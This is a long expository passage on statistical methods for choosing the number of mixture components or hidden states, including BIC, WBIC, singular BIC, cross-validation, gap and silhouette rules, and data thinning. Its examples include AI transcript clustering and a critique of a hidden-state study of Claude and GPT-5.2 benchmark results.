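Suppose every regime has a 0.9 probability of staying, and the analyst's software splits a regime that is active 40% of the time into two equal clones. If the system picks between the clones at random, average persistence drops by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18, from 0.90 to 0.72. If it alternates strictly between them, average persistence drops to 0.54. If it almost never swaps, average persistence stays near 0.90. All these versions fit the data equally well, so persistence measured with too many states partly reflects which version the software happened to find.

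Harrasse and colleagues remark that no likelihood-based criterion can distinguish the clones from the true system. That is right for the likelihood alone, but a penalty on extra parameters can still reject the split. In their BIC, a model with K states has K(K − 1) + K(d² + d + d(d + 1)/2) parameters for vectors with d entries. With d = 3, going from four states to five adds 26 parameters. Over 10,000 steps, this raises the BIC penalty by about 120 nats, while an exact clone does not improve the likelihood. The theorem is most worrying for analysts who fix K in advance or choose it by fit alone. It also shows only that clone solutions exist. A sudden fall in persistence as K rises may be a sign of splitting, but the absence of a fall is weak evidence against it, since clones that rarely swap leave persistence almost unchanged.

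### The learning coefficient

The marginal likelihood of a singular model is still well defined. What fails is BIC's approximation to it, and the statistician Sumio Watanabe found the replacement. As Watanabe (2012) sets out in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, when n is large,

−ln p(y | K) ≈ −ℓ₀ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

where ℓ₀ is the log-likelihood at the best possible parameter values. The learning coefficient λ takes the place of half the parameter count, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. In a regular model λ = p/2 and m = 1, which gives back half of BIC. In a singular model with a smooth, positive prior, λ is at most p/2 and often much smaller.

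The coefficient describes how much of the prior fits the data well. With n data points, we can hardly distinguish the true distribution from those whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is below about 1/n. In a regular model, the parameter values within this limit form a small ball about 1/√n wide, whose volume shrinks like n^(−p/2). In a mixture with a surplus component, they form a band along every line of correct values. The band has far more volume than the ball, so the model's penalty is smaller.

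For the mixture (1 − a) · N(0, 1) + a · N(b, 1), with data from N(0, 1) and a prior that is positive around a = b = 0, the calculation is short:

1. The ratio of the mixture density to the true density is 1 + a(e^(bx − b²/2) − 1). Near a = b = 0 this is approximately 1 + abx, and the divergence is approximately a²b²/2.
2. Apart from random fluctuations, the marginal likelihood divided by the likelihood of the truth therefore behaves like the integral of exp(−na²b²/2) over a and b.
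3. For a fixed a above 1/√n, the integral over b is that of a Gaussian curve whose width is proportional to 1/(a√n).
4. Integrating 1/(a√n) from a = 1/√n to a = 1 gives (½ ln n)/√n.
5. The negative log of this is ½ ln n − ln ln n plus a constant, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The result agrees with Watanabe's general rule. If the divergence behaves like a product of powers u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and the prior is positive and smooth, λ is the smallest value of 1/(2kⱼ) and m is the number of coordinates that reach it. Here k₁ = k₂ = 1, so both coordinates give 1/2, which means λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

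With 1,000 observations, the penalty is 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.52 nats, while BIC's penalty for the same two parameters is 6.91 nats. Ignoring the constant terms that both formulas drop, BIC overstates the odds against the second component by a factor of about 220.

Drton and Plummer tested the theory on a slightly larger model in which both means are free. BIC's coefficient for the model's three parameters is 3/2, but the learning coefficient is 3/4 if the data come from a single Gaussian. They simulated samples of 50 to 100 observations and estimated each marginal likelihood with ten million draws from the prior. They then divided it by the likelihood under the true distribution and measured how twice the log of this ratio changed with ln n. The slope was −2.98 for data from two well-separated components, close to the −3 that BIC implies. It was −1.62 for data from a single Gaussian, close to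 the theoretical −1.5, so the correction matters even in small samples.

The proofs that BIC finds the true K in large samples still hold, because they don't depend on BIC approximating the marginal likelihood. But when one of the models has a surplus component, a difference in BIC no longer translates into a Bayes factor.

The formula can't be fixed simply by replacing p/2 with λ, because λ depends on the true distribution, including the true number of components, which is what the analyst wants to know. The next two criteria avoid this circularity in different ways.

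### WBIC

Watanabe's solution is the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which estimates the whole expression without calculating λ. For each K, the analyst:

1. raises the likelihood to the power 1/ln n, which is 0.145 for 1,000 observations, and multiplies it by the prior;
2. draws parameter values from the resulting distribution, which is much more spread out than the ordinary posterior;
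3. averages the negative log-likelihood of the data over the draws.

This works because the average log-likelihood rises as the power goes from 0 to 1, and its mean over that range exactly equals the log marginal likelihood. The average must therefore equal the log marginal likelihood at some single power, and Watanabe proved that this power approaches 1/ln n as the sample size n grows. His conditions hold if the true distribution belongs to the fitted family, but they can fail for a singular model if the distribution lies outside that family.

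WBIC's main drawback is the computation it requires. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) presents WBIC as needing less computation than older methods, which sample at a series of powers. But it still needs a separate sampling run for each K, and samplers can get stuck on one peak of a mixture just as EM can. Variational Bayes, a common and faster substitute for sampling, does not solve the problem, because its approximation has a different coefficient of ln n in singular models, as *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) explains. WBIC also requires a full prior on the parameters, which BIC does not.

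WBIC slightly overestimates a model's log marginal likelihood. In *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Imai (2019) fitted a two-component mixture to 1,000 datasets simulated from a single Gaussian. With 50 observations per dataset, the log marginal likelihood averaged −74.32 and WBIC's estimate averaged −73.36. With 200 observations, the figures were −288.84 and −287.81. An adjustment computed from the same draws as WBIC removed a little more than half of the error. An error of one nat will rarely change the choice of K unless two candidates are nearly tied.

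### Singular BIC

Drton and Plummer's singular BIC uses the known values of λ, but averages over the possible truths:

1. For each candidate K and each possible true number j up to K, it takes the maximum log-likelihood with K components and subtracts the penalty that would be right if j were the truth.
2. It converts these scores into approximate marginal likelihoods and averages them, giving more weight to values of j that the data support.
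3. The weights depend on the marginal likelihoods that the method is trying to find, so it solves for them in order from the smallest model upwards. Each step is a quadratic equation with one positive solution.

The method needs no sampling, gives the same answer as BIC for regular models, and never penalises a model more heavily than BIC does. Drton and Plummer also proved that it is consistent under general conditions.

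In *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, Robert and Rousseau (2016) objected that someone must work out the learning coefficients before using Drton and Plummer's criterion, which restricts it to a few families of models. Drton and Plummer's answer is to use upper bounds, which are easier to derive, where the exact values are unknown. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) derives one of these bounds, for mixtures of binomial distributions, by a different method.

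The bounds also show how much the chosen number of classes depends on the prior. For latent class models, Drton and Plummer use a Dirichlet prior on the class weights with a parameter φ. Setting φ = 1 makes all combinations of weights equally likely, and larger values discourage nearly empty classes. Their version of the criterion subtracts a penalty of (φ/2) · ln n nats for each surplus class. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 transcripts and ten behaviours, adding a fourth class raised the log-likelihood by 15 nats. If there are really three classes, the penalty for a fourth is 3.5 nats with φ = 1 and 17.3 nats with φ = 5, compared with 38 nats under BIC. The fourth class would therefore be accepted at φ = 1 and rejected at φ = 5.

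Drton and Plummer looked for a sensible default by reusing simulation designs from Nylund and colleagues. The table covers two designs, each with eight yes/no items and four true classes. In the unequal design, the classes make up about 5%, 10%, 14% and 71% of the population. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 100 samples in which the criterion chose four classes.

| Class sizes | n | BIC | Singular BIC, φ = 4 | Singular BIC, φ = 3 |
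|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 3% | 85% | 61% |
| Equal | 100 | 53% | 96% | 62% |
| Equal | 200 | 98% | 96% | 78% |
| Unequal | 300 | 7% | 76% | 72% |
| Unequal | 500 | 47% | 98% | 82% |
| Unequal | 1,000 | 98% | 100% | 91% |

Singular BIC improves greatly on BIC where BIC is weakest, in small samples and with rare classes. Someone looking for an uncommon type of failure in 300 to 500 transcripts has good reason to try it. However, the result depends on the choice of φ. With φ = 1, singular BIC nearly always chose six classes, the maximum allowed. Drton and Plummer recommend setting φ to half the number of items or slightly more. Theory supports that threshold, but they tested it on only four designs, all with the correct kind of component, so it is prudent to report the result for several values of φ.

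### Bootstrapping the likelihood ratio

An analyst who prefers a significance test can simulate the distribution that the chi-squared law fails to provide. Celeux and colleagues describe the procedure, which Geoffrey McLachlan proposed in 1987:

1. Fit K and K + 1 components to the data and compute the likelihood-ratio statistic.
2. Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted K-component model.
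3. Fit both models to each artificial dataset and compute the statistic again.
4. Reject K components if the original statistic exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

The test needs neither a prior nor a learning coefficient, but it takes a great deal of computation. With 200 artificial datasets and 20 random starts for each fit, a single comparison requires 8,000 runs of EM, and the analyst has to repeat the procedure for each successive K. Using too few random starts for the artificial datasets is risky. If EM often misses their best fit with K + 1 components, the simulated statistics will be too small and the test will reject K too often.

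The test is also biased because its artificial data come from estimated parameters, as the true ones are unknown. A second layer of simulation can reduce this bias, but with 200 datasets in each layer, one comparison requires 40,000 datasets. A test at the 5% level also wrongly adds a component about 5% of the time however large the sample is, so its probability of choosing the true K does not approach 1 as it does with BIC.

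### Priors on the number of components

A fully Bayesian analysis can treat K as unknown. In a mixture of finite mixtures, the analyst puts a prior on K and a prior on the weights and parameters given K, then uses the data to compute a posterior probability for each number of components. Surplus components do no harm here because the method uses the marginal likelihood itself rather than BIC's approximation to it. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, explain that the posterior probability of the true K tends to one as the sample grows, for almost all parameter values. This requires that the component family is correct, its mixtures are identifiable apart from the order of the components, and the prior gives the true K a positive probability.

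Many analysts use a Dirichlet process mixture instead, partly because convenient software for it was available earlier. This model has infinitely many components, only some of which appear in a finite sample. A concentration parameter α controls how readily new clusters appear. With α = 1, the prior expected number of clusters is about 7.5 for 1,000 observations and 14.4 for a million.

Miller and Harrison proved that when α is fixed, the posterior on the number of clusters does not concentrate on the true number. Suppose all n observations come from one component. Relative to a single cluster, a partition that puts one particular observation in its own cluster has prior odds of about α/n. There are n such partitions, and the likelihood reduces the odds of a typical one only by a constant factor. The odds that some observation sits alone therefore stay roughly constant as n grows. In a mixture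 of finite mixtures with a uniform prior on the weights, the same odds shrink roughly as 1/n, because that prior makes very small clusters rare.

The difference also appears in modest samples. When Miller and Harrison simulated data from three Gaussian components, the Dirichlet process mixture kept adding tiny extra clusters, while the mixture of finite mixtures concentrated on three. The two models gave almost the same estimates of the overall density, so the extra clusters matter only to analysts who want to interpret the number of clusters.

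Defenders of the Dirichlet process reply that in practice few people fix α, and most give it a prior and infer it from the data. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that this can restore consistency. As evidence for a small number of clusters accumulates, the posterior for α concentrates near zero, and the odds of an extra cluster also go to zero. They also prove that the posterior on the number of clusters remains inconsistent in the same settings if α is fixed.

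The main theorem covers only one-dimensional data whose components all have the same shape and a limited range, such as uniform or truncated Gaussian distributions. The true components must not overlap, which also makes them the easiest to count. The prior on α must behave like a power of α near zero and have a thin enough upper tail. A gamma distribution qualifies if its rate parameter is high enough, and for a single uniform component the proof uses a rate of at least 38. With a shape parameter of 1, that puts the prior mean of α at 1/38 or less, which already favours very few clusters. The theorem shows that Dirichlet process mixtures can recover K in some cases, but it is little reason to expect the same for overlapping groups of embeddings. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) note in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* that it is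 unclear whether the result extends to multivariate Gaussians with unknown covariance, the usual choice for clustering.

Chaumeny and colleagues also measured how much the inconsistency matters in finite samples. In their simulations, Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the number of clusters only to a limited degree, and summarising the posterior draws with a suitable method could often correct the error. The two models frequently gave similar results, and a wrong component shape could make both overestimate the number considerably.

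## Cross-validation and resampling

AIC uses theory to predict how much worse a fitted model will do on new data. Cross-validation measures this directly by fitting the model to one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. Calculating the score doesn't require a parameter count, prior or learning coefficient, so the score is no harder to justify when the model has surplus components. But the analyst has to fit many more models and decide how to divide the data.

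### Scoring each K on held-out data

Smyth (1998), in *Model selection for probabilistic clustering using cross-validated likelihood*, sets out the procedure for mixture models:

1. Divide the observations at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Fit mixtures with K = 1, 2, 3 and so on to the training part.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of the test part under each fitted mixture, without refitting.
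4. Repeat with new random divisions, average the scores for each K, and choose the K with the highest average.

Like AIC, cross-validation is meant to select the K whose fitted model has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, but it works whether or not that distribution is a mixture of the assumed kind. However, the score is for a model fitted only to the training data, and that model is somewhat worse than one fitted to all the data.

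The more familiar v-fold cross-validation cuts the data into v equal folds and tests on each fold once. In Smyth's earlier simulations with Gaussian mixtures, ten-fold cross-validation was often unreliable and BIC tended to choose too few components. Random half-and-half splits worked about as well as an approximate Bayesian method, and 20 to 50 splits seemed to be enough for most problems.

Smyth applied the half-splits to a disputed question in meteorology, whether winter weather in the Northern Hemisphere switches between a few distinct patterns. The data were 3,960 daily maps of atmospheric pressure from 44 winters, reduced to their first two principal components (the two directions in which the maps vary most). With K from 1 to 15, the held-out likelihood was highest at three clusters, whereas BIC was best at one by a substantial margin. The three cluster centres resembled three patterns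 that meteorologists had already found with a different clustering method.

Smyth also exponentiated the scores to turn them into probabilities, and three clusters received a probability above 0.999 in every repetition. That figure overstates the certainty, because it ignores how much the scores varied between splits, and three clusters did not score best on every split. The result also depended on the number of principal components. Three clusters scored best with few components, but from about six the method chose one cluster, since an unrestricted Gaussian then has 28 parameters, including its weight. Anyone who compresses embeddings before clustering them faces the same problem.

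Christiansen (2006) gives a stronger reason for doubt in *Atmospheric circulation regimes*, where k-means and mixture models both found several clusters in artificial data that resembled the pressure maps but came from a skewed distribution with a single peak. Held-out likelihood can't detect this error, because three Gaussians do predict new data from a skewed distribution better than one. Agreement with earlier studies adds little support, since they analysed largely the same weather.

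Cross-validation does better when the clusters are real and have the assumed shape. *A Novel Multi-view Mixture Model Framework for Longitudinal Clustering* (2026) sorts the same subjects into two sets of clusters at once. In two simulations with 1,000 subjects, its five-fold held-out likelihood was highest for the true pair of cluster counts.

The method extends to sequences if there are enough of them. In *Clustering Sequences with Hidden Markov Models*, Smyth generated 40 sequences of 200 steps, half from each of two HMMs. The two HMMs produced the same overall distribution of values and differed only in their probability of switching state at each step, which was 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other. Twenty random half-splits of the sequences gave a clear peak at two clusters.

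A single long sequence is harder to divide because neighbouring steps are dependent. Celeux and Durand (2008), in *Selecting Hidden Markov Model State Number with Cross-Validated Likelihood*, propose two solutions. The first is a fixed half-sampling scheme, which can fit the model on the odd-numbered steps and test it on the even-numbered ones. This is possible because every second step of an HMM also follows an HMM, with the transition matrix squared. The second treats the held-out steps as missing values and adapts EM accordingly. Half-sampling looked promising in their experiments on simulated and real data.

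### Why cross-validation keeps more components than BIC

Cross-validation carries an implicit penalty per parameter, which we can compare with those of AIC and BIC. Take a regular model with one unnecessary parameter. On the data used for fitting, the parameter raises the log-likelihood by half a nat on average. On new data, a parameter estimated from m training observations costs about 1/(2m) nats per observation, or n/(2m) over n observations. The held-out score therefore behaves like the ordinary log-likelihood minus ½ + n/(2m) for each parameter. In the notation used for AIC and BIC, this gives

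c = 1 + n/m

Leaving out one observation at a time makes the training size m almost equal to the sample size n, so the penalty per parameter is c = 2, as in AIC. Ten folds give c = 2.1, and half-splits give c = 3, as in AIC3. BIC's c is 6.9 at n = 1,000 and grows with n. To match BIC at that sample size, cross-validation would have to train on only about 17% of the data.

For the invented example of 1,000 transcripts, the approximation implies that ten-fold cross-validation would probably select four classes, as AIC did, and that half-splits would narrowly select three. On BIC, three classes scored 46 points better than four.

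*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) illustrates the problem with two models for data that come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The smaller model fixes the mean at 0, and the larger one estimates it from the training data. The larger model wins on a test part if the test average has the same sign as the training average and is more than half as large. For large n, the chance that each rule wrongly prefers the larger model is:

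| Rule | Chance of keeping the unnecessary mean |
|---|---|
| One half-and-half split | 35% |
| Ten folds | 18% |
| Average of many random half-splits | 8% |
| BIC, n = 1,000 | 0.9% |

The three cross-validation figures don't fall as n grows. They may also explain why Smyth found half-splits more reliable than ten folds. The exact percentages don't apply to choosing K, because a surplus mixture component is not a regular parameter.

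The remedy is to make the test part much larger than the training part. When both models are correct and have a fixed number of parameters, the ratio of test size to training size must grow without limit as n increases. Ordinary folds don't meet this requirement, but reversed folds, which train on one fold and test on all the others, can meet it if the number of folds increases with n. *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures* (Yang, 2007) shows that the requirement disappears for more flexible methods whose error shrinks more slowly. These results concern regression, but they help explain why no standard number of folds makes cross-validation consistent for K. A small training part may also contain too few observations from a rare cluster for that cluster to be found.

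### Error between folds and the one-standard-error rule

The average scores are uncertain, so the K with the best average may have scored highest by chance. Many analysts therefore use the one-standard-error rule. They estimate the standard error of the best average from the spread of its fold scores, then choose the smallest K whose average is within one standard error of the best.

*Finite Mixtures of Generalized Estimating Equations for Clustering Multivariate Correlated Outcomes* (2026) uses this rule to group sites that each have several measurements. It also hides some measurements at the test sites, assigns each site to a group using the visible ones, and computes the score from the hidden ones. The same approach would suit checklists of AI failures. Some marks would be used to assign a held-out attempt to a class, and the rest would be used to test predictions based on that class.

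The usual standard error has two weaknesses. The folds share training data, so their scores are not independent, and *Cross-validation* (2021) cites a 2004 proof that a single round of cross-validation can't provide an unbiased estimate of the standard error. The rule also ignores the fact that all the models face the same test observations. Suppose five folds give these invented scores:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
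|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | −410 | −395 | −430 | −402 | −418 | −411 |
| K = 3 | −406 | −392 | −425 | −398 | −414 | −407 |

The standard error of the average score for K = 3 is 5.8 nats, so the one-standard-error rule accepts K = 2. But K = 3 scored better on every fold, by 4 nats on average, and the standard error of that difference is only 0.3. Most of the spread in scores comes from some folds being harder than others for both models.

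*Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) describes this problem in counting resonances, which are peaks in the rate at which atomic nuclei react with neutrons. The original rule found far too few resonances. A modified rule that accounts for the correlation between models came close to the true density of resonances, but the researchers chose its threshold because it gave nearly unbiased results in their application.

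Neither version guarantees the right K. *A Deep Learning Model for Spatially Clustered Data via Differentiable Cluster Assignment* (2026) presents a model that divides a map into K regions and fits a separate neural network in each. The simulated maps had three regions, and three-fold cross-validation with the one-standard-error rule chose a K from two to five. Each row shows the percentage of 100 simulations in which the rule chose each K.

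| Simulated data | n | K = 2 | K = 3 (true) | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 600 | 2 | 71 | 21 | 6 |
| Independent errors | 1,200 | 0 | 52 | 35 | 13 |
| Correlated errors, uneven sampling | 600 | 5 | 51 | 30 | 14 |
| Correlated errors, uneven sampling | 1,200 | 0 | 29 | 44 | 27 |

More data made the choice of the number of regions worse. A model with four regions can split a true region in two and still predict almost as well, so its score stays close to the best. As the amount of data grows, the standard error shrinks, and so does the tolerance that favours fewer regions.

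Choosing the wrong K did little harm to prediction. With correlated errors and 1,200 observations, the average squared error was 0.546 when cross-validation chose K and 0.558 when the researchers fixed K at three, a difference well within simulation error. They conclude that analysts who want to interpret the regions should fix K in advance, unless they have a separate criterion for complexity or stability.

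### Hidden states in answers from Claude and GPT-5.2

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues used held-out likelihood to choose K in their July 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model completed a reasoning session, with BoolQ (yes/no questions) followed by RACE-H (a multiple-choice reading test), and a coding session, with DS-1000 (data-science problems) followed by MBPP (Python problems).

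Their model is an HMM in which each benchmark has its own success rate in each state. For every K, they fitted it to the first 70% of a session and computed the probability of the last 30%, averaged over 5,000 draws from the posterior distribution of the parameters. The logs of these probabilities were:

| Session | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.427 | −72.228 | −72.215 | **−72.212** |
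| Claude, coding | **−21.539** | −23.120 | −23.047 | −22.950 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | **−70.203** | −70.374 | −70.379 | −70.369 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.633 | −25.404 | −25.363 | **−25.341** |

The researchers used one state for Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning, and three states for the other two sessions. Four states scored slightly higher for those two sessions but would have needed 1.78 times as much computation. By the same reasoning, two states would be preferable to three, since two would need less than half the computation.

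The more important comparison is with a single-state model, in which outcomes are independent within each benchmark. Three states improve the score for Claude's reasoning by 0.21 nats over the whole test segment, making the observed sequence about 24% more probable. The session lengths are unreported, but if Claude succeeded on about 89% of the test tasks, a score of −72.4 implies roughly 200 tasks, so the gain is about 0.001 nats per task.

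The gain of 0.21 nats from three states over one is too small to support choosing three, and a single split gives no standard error for it. Averaging over posterior draws adds its own error, which would be about 0.02 nats if the test log-likelihood varied by one nat between independent draws. That error is already larger than the differences between two, three and four states.

The order of the tasks creates a further problem. The study weights BoolQ and RACE-H by their sizes, at 48.3% and 51.7%. If the session had the same mix, Claude finished BoolQ a little before the halfway point. About 69% of the training tasks would then be BoolQ questions, and the test segment, which starts at 70%, would contain only RACE-H. The score would therefore measure how well states learned mainly from yes/no questions predict answers on a reading test, and would give no evidence about held-out BoolQ tasks.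 BoolQ tasks would reach the test segment only if they filled more than 70% of the session.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also shuffled Claude's results and refitted the model, keeping K at three for reasoning. A full shuffle removes any bunching of failures in time, so the 95% credible interval for Claude's reliability should have narrowed if bunching had made it wide. Instead, its width rose from 0.218 to 0.228. Shuffling in blocks, which preserves some of the order, gave a width of 0.205. The researchers take this as evidence that their main conclusion is robust to task order. A simpler explanation is that the width comes mostly from fitting three states, whether or not the order matters.

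Their synthetic test supports that explanation. They generated one dataset from an HMM whose states persisted with probability 0.90 and another with independent outcomes, then compared the three-state HMM with a model that assumes independence.

| Simulated outcomes | Fitted model | Error in estimated reliability | Interval width | Held-out log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | HMM | 0.0006 | 0.1621 | −716.73 |
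| Dependent | Independent | 0.0075 | 0.0244 | −737.65 |
| Independent | HMM | 0.0217 | 0.1457 | −718.23 |
| Independent | Independent | 0.0080 | 0.0257 | −717.93 |

When outcomes were dependent, the hidden Markov model (HMM) scored 21 nats higher than the simpler model, so held-out likelihood can detect persistent states when they are strong. Relative to the size of the score, this gain is about ten times the gain for Claude's reasoning. When outcomes were independent, the simpler model correctly scored higher, by 0.30 nats. The HMM's interval was still more than five times as wide as the simpler model's, so a wide interval is not evidence of dependence.

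The researchers warn that three is not the true number of states, and they caution against treating these artificial sessions as direct evidence about real conversations. A useful check would be to shuffle Claude's results within each benchmark many times, recompute the gain from three states each time, and count how often it reaches 0.21 nats.

### Rules for k-means and embeddings

K-means, as people usually run it on embeddings, provides no likelihood to cross-validate. The distance from held-out points to their nearest centre is a poor substitute, because it nearly always shrinks as centres are added. Analysts have developed other rules, and a simple case without clusters shows their limits. Suppose a language model's answers on whether to ban cars vary evenly from a firm no to a firm yes, so that their embeddings lie evenly along a line.

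The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie proposed in 2001, compares the data with artificial data that have no clusters. Let W(K) be the sum of squared distances from each point to its cluster centre. The analyst draws B reference datasets uniformly from a box around the data, clusters each one, and computes

Gap(K) = average of ln W(K) over the reference datasets − ln W(K) for the data

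The rule selects the smallest K for which Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K + 1) − s(K + 1), where s is the standard deviation of ln W across the reference datasets, multiplied by √(1 + 1/B). Unlike many rules, it can select K = 1, and it should do so when the answers lie along a straight line and the box is aligned with that line.

The gap statistic can fail badly if the data lie along a line that bends through many dimensions, as a path through embedding space may well do. Once the clusters are short enough for each piece of the curve to be nearly straight, doubling K divides W by about four, so ln W falls by 1.39. For uniform reference data in a box with 50 wide dimensions, doubling K reduces ln W by only about 0.03. The gap therefore keeps rising with K because the data don't fill the box, even though the answers form one continuous range.

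The silhouette, introduced by Peter Rousseeuw in 1987, compares each point's own cluster with the nearest other one:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

where a(i) is the average distance from point i to the other members of its cluster, and b(i) is the smallest average distance to the members of any other cluster. Analysts choose the K with the highest average silhouette. The formula needs at least two clusters, so the method can never report that there is only one.

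For answers spread evenly along a straight line, cutting the line in half gives an average silhouette of 0.63, and cutting it into thirds gives 0.59. Choosing the number of clusters with the highest average silhouette therefore gives two. On a common scale, values from 0.51 to 0.70 count as reasonable structure, even though these answers have no clusters.

High dimensions cause the opposite error by lowering the silhouette of well-separated clusters. For example, two spherical Gaussian clusters in 768 dimensions could have variance 1 in every direction and centres 10 units apart. Hardly any point would be closer to the wrong centre, but typical distances would be about 39.2 within a cluster and 40.4 between clusters, so the average silhouette would be only 0.03. An analyst who requires an average of at least 0.5 would reject these clusters.

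Prediction strength, proposed by Tibshirani and Walther in 2005, measures whether clusters found in one half of the data reappear in the other:

1. Split the data into a training half and a test half, and run k-means with the same K on each.
2. Assign every test point to the nearest centre from the training half.
3. For each cluster found in the test half, compute the share of its pairs of points that the training centres also place together.
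4. Take the lowest share among the clusters, average it over several splits, and choose the largest K for which it exceeds about 0.8 to 0.9.

With K = 1 the score is always 1, so this rule can also report a single cluster. It works well for a round cloud of points, because k-means can cut the cloud in two at any angle and usually cuts the two halves of the data differently. But if the points are spread evenly along a straight line, the best cut into K clusters is into K equal lengths. With enough data, k-means will find nearly the same cuts in both halves for any K, and the rule will accept as many clusters as the analyst tries. A cluster passes the 0.8 threshold even if the training centres assign 11% of its points to another cluster.

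Other stability methods draw many random subsamples, cluster each one, and measure how well the assignments agree on shared points. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random assignments. In 2006 Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál showed that in large samples stability depends on whether the clustering objective has a single best solution. For example, if four equal groups sit at the corners of a square, K = 2 is unstable because pairing them horizontally or vertically is equally good. If the square is stretched into a rectangle, one pairing is better than the other, and K = 2 becomes stable although there are still four groups.

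Stability is more useful for ruling out an interpretation than for confirming one. The spatial-cluster study also divided 21,613 house sales around Seattle into regions. Cross-validation chose five regions on four of five overlapping training sets and two regions on the other, but the five-region map changed noticeably more under subsampling than a three-region map did. This instability is a good reason not to name and describe the five regions, but it doesn't show that the housing market has three regions.

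Christiansen's artificial weather data suggest a better test for all these rules. The analyst can simulate single-peaked data with the same skewness and correlations as the real data, then run the entire procedure on the simulated data. If the procedure regularly finds four clusters there, finding four in the real embeddings is not evidence of distinct groups.

### Testing for differences after clustering

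Testing whether cluster averages differ is a poor way to validate clusters if the test uses the same measurements as the clustering. It will almost always find a difference, because the algorithm has already separated high values from low ones.

Splitting 100 observations from a single Gaussian with variance 1 at the mean produces two groups whose averages differ by about 1.60, while the standard deviation within each group is only 0.60. An ordinary t-test between the groups gives a statistic of about 13 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. The false-positive rate is practically 100%, and more data make the p-value smaller.

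Splitting the sample does not help. Suppose the analyst finds the centres in one half of the data and assigns each point in the other half to the nearest centre. The assignment still depends on the values that the test will compare, so the two groups still differ by construction.

Comparing clusters on a measurement that played no part in forming them is much safer than comparing them on one that did. Someone who clusters conversations by topic can fairly test whether an AI system makes more errors in one cluster than another, provided the topic embeddings are designed to contain no information about the errors. Even then, a difference shows only that error rates vary with topic, because the two halves of a continuous range of topics would also differ if errors became steadily more common along it.

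### Data thinning

Data thinning divides every observation into two independent parts, so that one part can form the clusters and the other can test them. For a Gaussian measurement X with known variance σ², the analyst draws a standard Gaussian number Z and computes

X₁ = εX + σ√(ε(1 − ε)) · Z and X₂ = X − X₁

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If X has mean μ, then X₁ has mean εμ and variance εσ², while X₂ has mean (1 − ε)μ and variance (1 − ε)σ². The added noise makes the covariance of X₁ and X₂ exactly zero, and since both are Gaussian they are independent. In the example of the single Gaussian, clusters formed on X₁ would therefore show no systematic difference on X₂.

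Thinning also makes squared distance usable for choosing K. The analyst clusters the X₁ values, keeps those assignments, and measures the squared distance from each X₂ value to its cluster's centre, after multiplying the centre by (1 − ε)/ε to put it on the same scale as X₂. An unnecessary cluster tends to increase this distance because it fits noise that is absent from X₂. Every observation contributes to both parts, so a rare cluster keeps all its members.

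*Group Identification and Variable Selection in Multivariable Mendelian Randomization with Highly-Correlated Exposures* (2025) extends the idea to five folds for choosing a tuning parameter in a genetic analysis. It divides each measurement into five independent parts, fits the model to the sum of four, scores it on the fifth, and averages the results over the five choices of held-out part. If the parts are equal, each fit uses 80% of the information in every measurement.

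A larger ε gives clearer clusters but leaves less information for testing them. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026), which evaluates models that estimate local averages from survey data, found that the best ε depends on the model.

The method also depends on knowing the distribution and its variance. If the analyst uses τ² when the true variance is σ², the two parts have covariance ε(1 − ε)(σ² − τ²). Estimating the variance within clusters that k-means has already formed is an easy mistake to make. In the example above, this gives 0.36 when the true variance is 1. With ε = ½, the two parts then have a correlation of 0.47, and a t-test on 100 observations from the single Gaussian gives a statistic of about 4, which is again a false positive.

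Embeddings are hard to thin because their variance is rarely known and their entries are usually correlated, so the analyst needs a whole covariance matrix. A single yes/no mark can't be divided into two informative independent parts, though an analyst can thin a count of successes over several attempts by dividing the attempts.

Even a valid test on thinned data checks only whether the clusters have different means. The answers along the line from no to yes would pass, because those at one end differ from those at the other, but they would still form a continuous range.

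## How the chosen number changes with sample size

The number of clusters an analyst reports tends to rise with the amount of data, for two reasons. Small samples miss some of the rarer categories, which appear as more data are added. Large samples reveal slight mismatches between the data and the assumed shape of a cluster, and adding clusters to cover these mismatches improves the fit. The first kind of growth stops once every category has appeared, but the second can continue indefinitely.

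A small sample may therefore contain fewer clusters than the mixture has components. *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models* (2024) notes that maximum-likelihood methods usually treat the two numbers as equal, which is risky with ten observations, a common sample size in research on language model uncertainty.

### Meanings that have not appeared yet

One way to measure a language model's uncertainty about a question is to ask it the same question ten times and count the different answers. This requires a rule for when two answers have the same meaning. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are written differently but mean the same thing. Under the usual rule, mutual entailment, two answers share a meaning if each implies the other. "In July 1969" implies "in 1969", but not the reverse, so these count as two meanings.

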